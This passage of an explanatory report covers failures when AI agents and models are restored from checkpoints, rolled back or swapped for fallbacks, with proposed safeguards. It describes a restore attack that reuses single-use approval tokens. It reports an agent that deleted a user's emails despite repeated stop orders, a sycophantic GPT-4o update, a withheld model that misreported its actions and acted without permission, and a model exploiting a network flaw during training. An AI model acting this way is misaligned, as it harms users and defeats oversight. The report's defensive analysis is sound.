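### Approvals that can be used again

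A restore can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. In another scenario from Zheng and colleagues, an employee asks an agent to delete one customer's data, and a manager approves the request with a single-use token. After the agent deletes the data, the employee restores the agent to the moment just after the approval, when it still had the unused token, and tells it to delete a different customer's data.

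Whether this works depends on the service that checks the token. A service that verifies only the token's digital signature will accept it again, as happened in both trials, whereas the service that kept a list of used tokens rejected every attempt. Two trials are very few, but the result follows almost directly from how the services work. Restoring a server can also make a used token valid again. A user of HashiCorp Vault, a system for storing passwords and keys, reported that a single-use token reappeared after a database restore.

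### Changing the order of acting and recording

An agent can record each payment before making it to avoid paying twice, but if it crashes between the two steps, the restored agent will find the record and skip a payment that was never made. If the agent records payments after making them, a crash between the steps leads it to pay twice.

*Safe to Resume?* tested acting before recording and recording before acting on 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources. In each test, the researchers triggered a failure between the two steps, then resumed from the latest checkpoint. Acting first went wrong in 90 workflows and recording first in 93, so neither order reliably prevents errors when a failure happens at that point. The rates are high because every test included such a failure, and they don't predict how often an agent in service would go wrong.

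The order still affects which mistake the company has to deal with. A supplier will complain about a missing payment but may not mention a duplicate one. A duplicate fire alarm message is clearly better than none.

### What frameworks do when they resume

Developers could plan for these failures more easily if frameworks handled finished work the same way after a restart. CrewAI's documentation says that restoring a checkpoint does not repeat completed work. The LlamaIndex Workflows documentation warns that earlier steps may run again and asks developers to make that safe. LangGraph's documentation describes reusing the stored results of steps that succeeded.

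In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) proposes six properties that a framework should guarantee and tests five frameworks for them, using the versions current in July 2026.

| Property | What it requires | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | A resumed run continues from the last saved state | CrewAI rebuilt its state from the starting values |
| Effect exactly-once | An external effect happens at most once, however often the run stops and resumes | CrewAI repeated completed work, and so did LangGraph after a crash |
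| Fork determinism | If someone deliberately answers one question in two ways, each branch follows its own answer | LangGraph used the first answer for both branches |
| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save data that break its own format | LangGraph saved such data without a warning |
| Consume-once | One approval serves one resume | LangGraph complied when resumes came one after another, but not when they came together |
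| Recovery determinism | Identical saved data lead to the same choice of what to repeat | LangGraph, the only framework tested for this, complied |

Most of the tests use no language model. Khan runs scripted steps, interrupts them with an error or by killing the process, and records each effect in a counter or ledger outside the framework. A CrewAI test shows most clearly why the outside count is needed. The first step finished, the second crashed, and CrewAI restored the checkpoint. It then ran the first step again, contrary to its documentation. It had also reset its state to the starting values, so the final total was 11, the correct number. If the first step had charged a credit card, the customer would have paid twice while the agent's own records looked right.

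LangGraph did not repeat finished work after a planned interruption, but it did after a crash. In a test with five save operations, Khan killed the process after each one in turn. LangGraph repeated completed work in all four cases where the run was unfinished. Another framework, pydantic-graph, failed to load its own checkpoint after a crash in the middle of a step, so it did not repeat any work but could not finish the run either.

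No two of the five frameworks behaved alike in the tests, so a developer who moves a payment workflow from one to another may lose a protection without seeing an error message. Khan makes no claim about how common these failures are in practice. The test code was still private when the paper appeared, so other researchers can't yet repeat the results.

An approved action can happen more than once if several processes resume a paused agent simultaneously. Khan paused a LangGraph run for a human decision, then had several processes resume it at the same moment with the same answer. With 16 processes, the approved action happened 16 times in every repetition. Across 720 test runs on two machines, with varying numbers of processes, the approved actions happened 3,970 times instead of 720.

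An approved step can run more than once because there is a gap between reading the approval and marking it as used. Any process that loads the paused run during this gap finds the approval unused and starts the step. The gap lasts about as long as the step. When the step took two seconds, four processes all ran it, even with their arrivals spread over as much as a second. A step that waits for a slow model or a payment service therefore leaves plenty of time for a second process to resume the run, perhaps because two servers have picked up the same click on "approve".

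LangGraph also mishandles changed answers. A person may return to a saved question and answer it differently to see the other outcome. LangGraph stored the second answer but followed the first. The same thing happened in all 80 runs that Khan made with live Claude models. In an earlier live trial, an agent charged 10 units after an approval. When it was resumed a second time with an edited decision, it charged the old amount again.

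A framework can't reliably guess what the caller wants when the answer "approve" arrives twice for the same question. The second message may be an accidental repeat, which the framework must ignore, or a request for a new branch, which it must act on. If the messages are identical, any fixed rule gets one of these cases wrong. A framework that acts at random with probability p is right with probability p when the caller wants a new branch and 1 − p when the message is a repeat, so in at least one case it errs at least half the time. Khan concludes that the message has to carry a label that distinguishes a repeat from a new branch.

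Khan's repair, a package called REMIT, sits between LangGraph and the checkpoint database. An early version tried to block a second process when that process recorded that it had used the approval, but LangGraph writes that record too late, while the approved step is already running. The working version acts when a process loads the paused run. The process must first enter a claim in the shared database, which accepts only one claim per approval. When two processes raced, one went ahead and the other stopped before running anything, in all ten repetitions on each of two databases. Users have to switch this protection on because inspecting a paused run can use up the claim unless they mark the request as an inspection.

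Durable-execution engines, an older kind of software for this job, log the result of each completed step and, after a crash, read the log instead of repeating the step. When Khan ran the same workload on one such engine, DBOS, it passed every test but took 2.9 to 5 times as long to act on an approval. That delay may be acceptable for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model. Even with such an engine, the developer must still supply a key for a payment at an outside bank.

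### Comparing the remedies

The natural way to address missing and inconsistent state is to restore more of the system at once. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that returns an agent's conversation and files to the same moment and adds a note about what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, agents that could go back succeeded 87.8 percent of the time, compared with 62.2 percent for agents that had to continue from their mistakes.

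The researchers then removed parts of the tool. Success fell to 65.9 percent when it restored the files but not the conversation. Restoring only the conversation lowered success to 43.9 percent, well below the result for agents that never went back to a checkpoint.

AgentRewind can't undo effects outside the project's files. It avoids repeating actions from before the checkpoint by reading their results from a log. But the duplicate payment to Bob came after the checkpoint, so the agent could learn about it only from the note about the failed attempt.

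A note to the restored agent has to separate effects of the abandoned attempt that the restore undid from effects that it didn't. If the agent created a settings file and the restore removed it, a note that the file exists will mislead the agent. A payment stays in place after the restore, so the agent needs to know about it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping general lessons from the abandoned attempt and treating its observations as history that the agent must check again.

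For payments, the simplest remedy is a stable key. The harness, not the model, should create it from the purpose of the action, such as "invoice 4471, first installment", so that the restored agent sends the same key even if the model rewrites everything else. A key based only on the invoice number would wrongly block the second installment. The bank has to support stable keys and keep them for at least as long as a pause may last.

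Many services don't accept keys. For those, the harness can keep an *effect ledger*, a record of external actions stored outside the checkpoint so that a restore doesn't erase it. The 96 workflows illustrate why one entry per action isn't enough. The harness should write one entry before acting and another when the result arrives. If a crash prevents the second entry, as with the interrupted price change in the web shop, the harness has to query the service to find out what happened before doing anything else. If the service can't provide that information, a person has to find out.

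Zheng and colleagues propose a defense that builds on such a ledger. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new external action with the logged ones. If the new action matched a logged one in substance, the agent would receive the old result and no second payment would go out. If they differed, for example in the recipient, the system would block the action until someone explicitly started a new branch. The system would also warn the agent about approvals the agent had already used.

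The researchers tested the attacks but did not implement this defense, so nobody knows how often the comparing model would make mistakes. An attacker might also try to deceive that model. A user who restored the agent because Bob was owed a second $500 would have to say so, or the system would treat the new payment as a repeat.

Keys and ledgers show the agent what it has already done, but not what others have changed. To catch those changes, the harness has to recheck the facts and approvals behind each pending action, which means computing Γ for the part of the saved state that the action uses. Services that accept approvals should keep their own list of used ones, because a restored agent's record of them may be wrong. Rechecking takes time, and facts or approvals can still change in the short gap between check and action, as they can in normal running.

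Compensating actions, such as refunds, are for cases where prevention has failed. They depend on the same records as the other remedies. An agent can't revoke its first access key if it has no record of it, and it won't ask Bob for a refund if it doesn't know it paid him twice. Compensating actions can also go wrong after a restore. An agent that crashes while issuing a refund may issue it again, so each compensating action needs its own idempotency key and ledger entry.

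If a developer has time for only one of these safeguards, adding a stable key to every payment probably prevents the most harm for the least work. The key doesn't stop an agent from using the wrong mailbox or exceeding a lowered approval limit, so an agent that may pause for hours also needs rechecks.

### Losing an instruction without a restart

An agent can lose part of its state even while it keeps running. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When a long task fills the window, many harnesses replace the older part of the conversation with a summary, which is called *compaction*. The agent then continues from the summary much as it would from a checkpoint, and its context no longer contains anything the summary left out.

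In February 2026, this apparently happened to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, who was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. She asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, she explains that this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction."

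The agent began deleting mail. Screenshots show messages from Yue at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. telling it to stop while it kept issuing commands. She finally ran to the computer and killed its processes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes this as a reported attempt to delete emails. In a later message, the agent said it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

Yue offered this explanation herself, and she was not entirely sure of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files and might have missed one. The agent's later account does little to show whether the summary kept her rule. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that when Yue asked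 the agent whether it remembered the rule, it said that it did and that it had violated it. Her question had just repeated the rule, so the agent could have given the same answer even if the summary had left the rule out.

If Yue's explanation is right, weeks of success on the test inbox gave her no evidence about what would happen after compaction, because that inbox never filled the context window. After the incident, the agent wrote her rule into a memory file. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, text in that file survives compaction, unlike an instruction in the chat. The rule is now harder to lose, but it still works only if the model follows it. A stronger protection would be to give the agent access to the inbox without permission to delete, or to have the mail tool hold every deletion until the user confirms it.

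## Returning to an earlier model version

When an update to a deployed model goes wrong, the developer can usually go back to the previous version. This rollback changes the model for everyone who uses it, whereas restoring an agent from a checkpoint returns one task to an earlier moment. Weeks or months of past use don't guarantee that the earlier version will be safe now, because it ran with the filters, stored data and customer software of that time, and a rollback leaves most of those as they are now.

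### What a rollback restores and what it leaves

A rollback restores the model's weights, and perhaps the system prompt if the developer saves the two together. The newer model's notes about users stay in the memory store, and its replies stay in their conversations. Safety filters are often released separately from the model, so they also stay at the newer version. Business customers keep the prompts they rewrote for the newer model and the programs they wrote to read its output format.

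Suppose the furniture maker runs a chatbot for its customers, and an update changes three parts of it at once.

- Model 1 sometimes revealed other customers' addresses. Model 2 has learned not to.
- Filter 1 blocked every reply with an address in it, including the showroom's. Filter 2 lets addresses through, because model 2 no longer needs the check.
- Memory 1 holds sentences such as "allergic to lacquer, never use it". Memory 2 holds tolerance scores such as "lacquer: 0", where 0 means that the customer can't tolerate any.

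| Model | Filter | Memory | Tested? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes, in service before the update | Works, but hides the showroom's address |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes, before the update went out | Works |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | **No** | Reveals addresses and may misread allergy scores |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | **No** | Reveals addresses |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | **No** | May misread allergy scores |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | **No** | Hides the showroom's address |
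| 2 | 1 | 2 | **No** | Hides the showroom's address |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | **No** | Probably works |

If the engineers roll back only the model, they get the result in the third row, which is the worst. Returning the memory to version 1 as well isn't simple, because they would have to either translate the scores back into sentences or restore an old copy and lose everything customers have told the chatbot since the update.

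If a system has n parts, each with an old and a new version, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations. Testing the whole system before and after an update covers two. With five parts, 30 combinations remain untested, though most will never occur. Engineers who upgrade one part at a time and test after each step cover n + 1 combinations, and if they roll back in reverse order, they use only those combinations. In an emergency, though, they are likely to revert only the part they blame, which may leave the system in an untested combination.

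The table shows two separate hazards. One is that restoring the old weights brings back any faults the update had fixed. These faults can be more dangerous than they were before the update if attackers have since learned about them. The other is that the earlier model does not fit what people have built since it was replaced, as with the allergy scores.

Another hazard is that a rollback takes time, and both versions serve users until it is complete. In December 2024, Microsoft moved Bing Image Creator to PR16, a new version of the image model DALL-E 3, and users complained that the pictures had become worse. Tweakers' *Microsoft rolt Bing Image Creator terug naar eerdere versie na klachten* reports that more than a week into the return to the previous version, PR13, all Pro users were back on it, but only a quarter of requests made with "boosts" were. Microsoft expected to need another two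 to three weeks. While both versions are in use, two people can get different results from the same request, and staff investigating a complaint have to find out which version produced the result.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

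| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The update reaches all users |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and changes its system prompt late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts a full rollback |
| Tuesday, April 29 | The rollback finishes, first for free users and then for paying ones |

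On Tuesday, free users got the earlier version back before paid subscribers did, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025). Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that everyone had it by late that day.

OpenAI changed the system prompt first because replacing text is much faster than replacing a model. Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the change. The old one contained the instruction "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one contained "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee initially blamed the old prompt. Willison notes in an update that OpenAI later corrected this and called the new prompt a temporary workaround. If the company had acted only on the first diagnosis, the faulty weights would have stayed in use.

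The full rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI said only that it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. In general, servers need time to load a different model, and an operator who switches too many at once may leave too few to handle the traffic.

Neither this account nor OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, says whether the restored model kept the temporary prompt. If it did, it ran with instructions written to restrain a different model. OpenAI also did not report removing any memories or conversations from the days of the faulty update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who reported that, after an hour of conversation, the model insisted the user was a messenger from God. If such a conversation stays in the user's history, the restored model may continue from it. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse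 in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts, and the small share of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations in OpenAI's release process tracked sycophancy, even though the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

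When OpenAI rolled back a sycophantic version of ChatGPT, the version it restored was also sycophantic, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The restored version dated from late March and was known internally as GG. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made the model too sycophantic. Going back further would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding, which OpenAI wanted to keep.

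OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, which may well be true compared with the April update. But its release process had no sycophancy test, so the company was probably relying on impressions when it chose which version to restore. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. They don't break the cases down by model version, so it is unknown how many involved GG.

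### What OpenAI has changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let behavior problems such as deception block a launch even when user numbers look good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and to announce subtle updates. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them. Most of the evidence since then also comes from OpenAI.

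OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and listed reduced sycophancy among the improvements in the model's system card, its public safety report. In the company's early measurements on live traffic, sycophancy was 69 percent lower for free users and 75 percent lower for paid users than with GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside experts also considered GPT-5 safer, though some users felt they had lost a friend.

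OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* compares the default model's August 15 version with its October 3 version, using new tests that include emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI reports that its work with mental health experts led to 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of its standards. If the October version had developed some other fault, this comparison would have given OpenAI an estimate of what users would lose in a rollback to the August version.

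By September 2026, OpenAI was treating a model's behavior as a reason to stop its release. The company describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model such as GPT-6 Astra even from internal use. It then withheld the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes acted without permission, OpenAI's head of safety systems said, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). Withholding the model fits the 2025 promise, although OpenAI may have had other reasons to be cautious after a summer of security incidents.

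The changes OpenAI promised in 2025 help it catch a bad update before release. They don't cover how to choose which earlier version to restore, or how to test that version with the memories, filters and prompts it will run with.

### Knight Capital's attempt to undo a deployment

OpenAI's rollback at least removed the faulty update. In August 2012, the stockbroker Knight Capital made its losses worse by removing new software from its servers. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets.

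Knight had written new code for its order router, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The code was for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on August 1. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

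Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. If anything switched it on again, it would send orders without stopping.

In late July, a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. On the morning of August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails before the market opened, each describing an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, so staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

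When trading began, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg. Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt at a repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The flagged orders that kept arriving then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million. The SEC did not estimate how much of the loss came from the failed repair. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying most of the findings (SEC, 2013).

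The old code had done no harm for years because no order carried the flag. By August 1, orders did carry it, and rolling back the servers' code didn't remove it. The rollback therefore gave seven working servers the same combination of old code and new orders that was already failing on the eighth. Copying the new code to the eighth server would have fixed the problem, but no one could have known that without finding the cause.

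Knight could have stopped the orders without diagnosing the fault by disconnecting the router from the market. The SEC found that Knight lacked the clear guidance it needed on when to do this. A developer with a misbehaving model can likewise stop it or roll it back. A rollback helps only if it reverts the part that contains the fault, whereas a stop works even if nobody knows the cause, though it has the hazards of any stop.

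Knight had also had a warning about the risks of changing a system's state. After a weekend disaster recovery test in October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses in others.

### Why versions clash

Knight is one company, so its case can't show which causes are common. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examines 123 upgrade failures in eight widely used systems that run across many machines, including the database Cassandra and the file system HDFS. It covers only failures that can't happen without an upgrade and excludes ordinary bugs in the new version.

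In 63 percent of the failures, the two versions were built on incompatible assumptions about the same data. For example, a new version of Mesos, a program that shares out computing work, required every saved checkpoint to contain an ID that the old version had never written, so the upgrade crashed every worker machine.

Another 33 percent came from the upgrade interfering with normal work. An HDFS client waits 30 seconds for a restarting machine, but an upgrade usually takes longer, so the client wrongly marked the machine as bad and stopped copying data to it. Settings that no longer worked caused 3 percent, and broken software libraries caused 2 percent.

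About 40 percent of the incompatibilities involved messages between machines, so they arose only while both versions were running. The rest involved stored data, and returning to the old version may not fix them. In one HDFS case, the new version read the old record of the file system but failed to build an index it needed. It then saved its own record without the index, which made every file inaccessible.

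These failures were also severe. Two-thirds affected all or most users, compared with 24 percent in an earlier study of failures of all kinds. Of the 112 failures with enough information to tell, developers caught only 42 before release.

The researchers found their cases by searching bug reports for the word "upgrade", and users who solved a problem by returning to the old version may never have reported it. The shares therefore describe reported failures, not the chance that an upgrade will fail. The study also did not cover rollbacks, which may well be harder, because developers usually write a new version to read the old one's data, while the old version was written before the new format existed.

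Seventy percent of the failures had obvious symptoms, such as a crash. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) describes one that was harder to notice. After a Cassandra upgrade, a request for one row of a table could return two, but only if someone had deleted the last column and the row ended exactly at the edge of a storage block. The paper's testing tool found 15 previously unknown data-format bugs in current versions of three systems, so such bugs remain common even in mature software.

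A language model is more likely than a conventional program to fail quietly, because it accepts any text as input. A conventional program might reject "lacquer: 0" as invalid, but model 1 will accept it and may interpret it to mean that the customer has no problem with lacquer.

Zhang and colleagues recommend putting a version number in all stored data and checking that number when reading the data. A chatbot's developer could label each memory with the version of the model that wrote it. After a rollback like OpenAI's, the developer could find the memories from the faulty version and review or hide them.

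### Restarting a training run from an earlier checkpoint

Developers also go back to earlier versions during training, after a crash or when the model has started to get worse. A training run can continue from saved weights alone, but it will differ from the original run.

The program that adjusts the weights, called the *optimizer*, has state of its own. Many large models train with an optimizer called Adam or a close relative. At each step, the training program computes a gradient g for each weight, which indicates how the weight should change. Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and changes the weight by about

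η · m / √v,

where η is the learning rate. Gradients are noisy and partly cancel out in m. If they were pure noise, then with Adam's usual setting, which gives each new gradient a weight of 0.1 in m, the ratio m/√v would typically be about 0.23 in size.

If a restart loses the step count and Adam's running averages of the gradient (m) and squared gradient (v), Adam has only the first new gradient, g, to use. It corrects for the short history, so m = g and √v = |g|, and the ratio m/√v is 1 or −1 for every weight. The first change is more than four times its usual size and may undo some of what the model has learned. Engineers can reduce this effect by starting with a low learning rate. Saving both averages avoids the problem, but a checkpoint then holds three numbers for each weight instead of one.

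A restarted run must also resume from the right place in the training data. Suppose a run should read 10,000 batches of examples, one per step, and restarts from step 5,500. If it goes back to the beginning of the data, it spends the remaining 4,500 steps on batches it has already seen and never reads the last 4,500. If the examples that teach the model to refuse dangerous requests are all in those unread batches, the model won't be trained on them, though the log will still show 10,000 completed steps.

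A random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, usually determines the order of the data. If the run restarts at the right position but with a different seed, the order changes. On average, 55 percent of the remaining 4,500 batches will be repeats, and about 2,475 unread batches will be skipped. Programs that make random choices throughout training also need the current state of their random number generator, because the original seed would restart the sequence.

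Restoring an earlier version exactly can repeat the fault that prompted the restore. While Google was training its language model PaLM, described in 2022, the training error sometimes jumped. The engineers went back about 100 steps and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches, and the jumps did not recur. When they trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, the error did not jump, so the cause was the combination of those weights and those batches.

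Safety results do not carry over to the restarted run. A test of the model at step 6,000 is not evidence about a model that was returned to step 5,500 and then trained differently.

Engineers also have to consider the fault when choosing a checkpoint. In September 2026, OpenAI suspended training of its most powerful models after one of them exploited a flaw in network settings to get answers from an outside chatbot. The Korea Times reports that the company plans to resume once it is confident it has fixed the issue. Repairing the network removes the opportunity to exploit that flaw, but if training has already rewarded a model for looking for such flaws, that tendency is in its weights, and the developer may need to restart from a checkpoint made before the rewards began.

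### Released weights

A developer can roll back only the copies of a model that it controls. If it has published the weights, it can take down the download page and release a corrected version, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines or the modified models made from them. Each user decides whether to switch, and someone who wants the faulty version, perhaps because it lacks a safety fix, can keep it indefinitely. Nobody can change the model of someone who uses open weights without that person's agreement, a protection that ChatGPT's users lacked in April 2025.

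## Fallback models, compressed weights and missing filters

A rollback restores a model that was previously in normal use, while a reduced mode keeps the system running without something it normally has, such as its best model, some precision in the weights, a filter or the main controller. Operators accept this because a weaker service is often better than none. The safety of a reduced mode depends on what is missing and how much of the earlier testing still applies.

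### When a weaker model takes over

Claude Fable 5, a language model that Anthropic released in June 2026, uses fallback models in everyday service. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check every request for signs of misuse, chiefly in cyberattacks and biology. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of a temporary suspension of the model, explains that when the classifiers block a request, the user gets a notice and the older Opus 4.8 receives it instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, blocked biology and chemistry requests now go to Opus 5, while blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8.

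Anthropic uses Opus 5 as the fallback for biology because it is weaker and can't give a malicious user as much help as Fable could. The company also set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. As a result, ordinary users also get answers from the fallback.

Users may not know what triggered a switch to the fallback model, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results. Suppose a furniture maker asks Fable to compare three wood preservatives. Fable opens a supplier's safety sheet, the toxicology section triggers a classifier, and Opus 5 takes over, although the furniture maker never mentioned biology. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then stays on Opus 5 until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead.

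What Opus receives depends on when the classifier blocks Fable. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, describes what happens when the block comes halfway through an answer. If the program streams the reply, showing text as the model writes it, Opus continues from Fable's partial text but doesn't get the reasoning behind it or any unfinished tool call. Without streaming, Opus starts the answer again. If Fable had worked out that one preservative corrodes brass hinges but hadn't yet written that in the answer, Opus would have to work it out again and might miss it.

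Dropping an unfinished tool call does no harm by itself, since the harness hasn't run it yet. Tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, may already have finished when the response is blocked. In that case the developer gets a refusal and can continue the partial response on another model without losing the completed work.

Developers who build agents on Fable have to request the fallback in every call. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that no account-wide setting exists, so the code behind a retry button can easily leave the request out. If several agents share a session, only the one that gets the refusal switches to the fallback model, so a single job may continue on two models.

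The switch can also be hard to see in the records. For about an hour after a fallback, the API may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model, and the text of those replies doesn't show the switch. A developer who logs only the requested model will record Opus's answers as Fable's. Each reply's usage record does identify the model that answered, however, and Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute, counts the requests that a fallback model answered.

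At launch, one of Fable's reduced modes weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without notifying users. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. Users could not tell a weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. Willison records that after an outcry among researchers, Anthropic apologized and replaced the hidden measure with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8.

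### The GPT-5 router fault

OpenAI ran into a similar problem by accident in August 2025. ChatGPT's new GPT-5 was several models, and a router, or autoswitcher, chose between a fast one and a slower one that reasons at length. The router broke on launch day. Altman said it had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports the episode alongside other user complaints that OpenAI was trying to address.

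Altman's statement gave no figures, so the number of bad answers is unknown. If his explanation is right, nothing was wrong with the models themselves, and testing each one separately would not have revealed the fault. Many users could no longer avoid the fault by choosing the older GPT-4o. OpenAI promised to restore that choice for paying users and to make clearer which model was answering.

Quality varied even when the router worked. The business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Willison quotes, pointed out that GPT-5 came first in one ranking at its highest reasoning setting but fell below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest. He added that a user could get both within one conversation. OpenAI also planned a reduced mode in which smaller "mini" versions would take over once users reached their message limits, until those limits reset, according to The Decoder (2025).

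### What a model picks up from its predecessor

A fallback model that takes over mid-conversation has to continue from earlier turns it didn't write. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. For every pairing of nine models, they had one model write the early turns and a second write the last turn, then compared the result with the second model's performance when it wrote every turn itself.

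One test adds new requirements at each of three turns, such as a word limit or a required keyword, and a conversation succeeds only if it meets all of them. GPT-5-nano, a small model, succeeded 13 percentage points more often after Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the early turns. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded almost 8 points less often after GPT-5-nano had written them. Of the 72 handoffs between different models, 18 made a statistically significant difference, while chance would produce about four. The 13-point gain and the nearly 8-point drop are the extremes among many results, and each comes from 200 conversations, so luck has probably inflated them.

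The researchers measured task success, not safety, so their results don't show whether a fallback model will refuse a request that its predecessor had partly agreed to. They do suggest that replaying old conversations through the fallback model would be an easy check before relying on it.

Longer tasks give the new model more to copy. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, had agents shop, plan trips and search the web over several sessions, and changed the model once along the way. The new model tended to adopt the habits in the history it inherited, such as the length of its search queries or how often it mentioned checking its work. For each habit, the researchers calculated

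π = (v_after − v_own) / (v_source − v_own),

where v_own is how often the new model shows the habit with its own history, v_source is how often the earlier model shows it, and v_after is how often the new model shows it after taking over. A π of 0 means no change and 1 means complete adoption. If a large model normally mentions checking in 50 percent of sessions, a small one in 10 percent, and the large one in 14 percent after inheriting the small one's history, then π = (14 − 50)/(10 − 50) = 0.9. Those numbers are invented, but in the shopping tasks Qwen3.5-27B did come close to the level of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B in how often it mentioned verification and the budget.

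Performance moved in the same direction, rising when a weaker model inherited a stronger one's history and falling when a stronger model inherited a weaker one's. The pattern held even when the researchers compared only histories with identical successes and failures, so inherited mistakes don't fully explain it.

Choi and colleagues also tried editing the history at the handoff. The table gives the average percentage of remaining tasks that the new model completed.

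| History passed on | From the small Qwen model to the large one | From the large Qwen model to the small one |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 23.7 | 28.6 |
| Everything except the reasoning | 25.3 | 12.5 |
| Summaries of each session | 29.9 | 14.7 |

When a strong model takes over from a weak one, giving it a summary instead of the full history protects it from the weak model's habits, though in the experiments the large model still did worse than with its own history. A weak model taking over does best with the full history. Opus is the weaker model when it takes over from Fable, and if this happens partway through a streamed reply, it doesn't receive the reasoning behind the partial answer. The experiments included no Claude models, and the researchers removed much more than Anthropic's API drops, so the loss may be far smaller with that API.

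Switching back to the main model is also hazardous, because the operator is likely to relax while the model works from the fallback's history and may check its work less than usual. If the furniture maker's agent has spent a weekend on a small model, a summary of that weekend is probably a better starting point on Monday than the full record, as long as the summary keeps every instruction and payment.

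### Compressed weights

An operator who is short of memory can keep the same model but store its weights less precisely, which is called *quantization*. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each. At 4 bits, each weight can take only sixteen values, and a model with 7 billion weights shrinks from 14 gigabytes to about 4. Kaya (2026) notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command.

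A common method takes the weights in groups of 64. If a is the smallest weight in a group and b the largest, the sixteen allowed values are evenly spaced from a to b, with a step of

s = (b − a) / 15.

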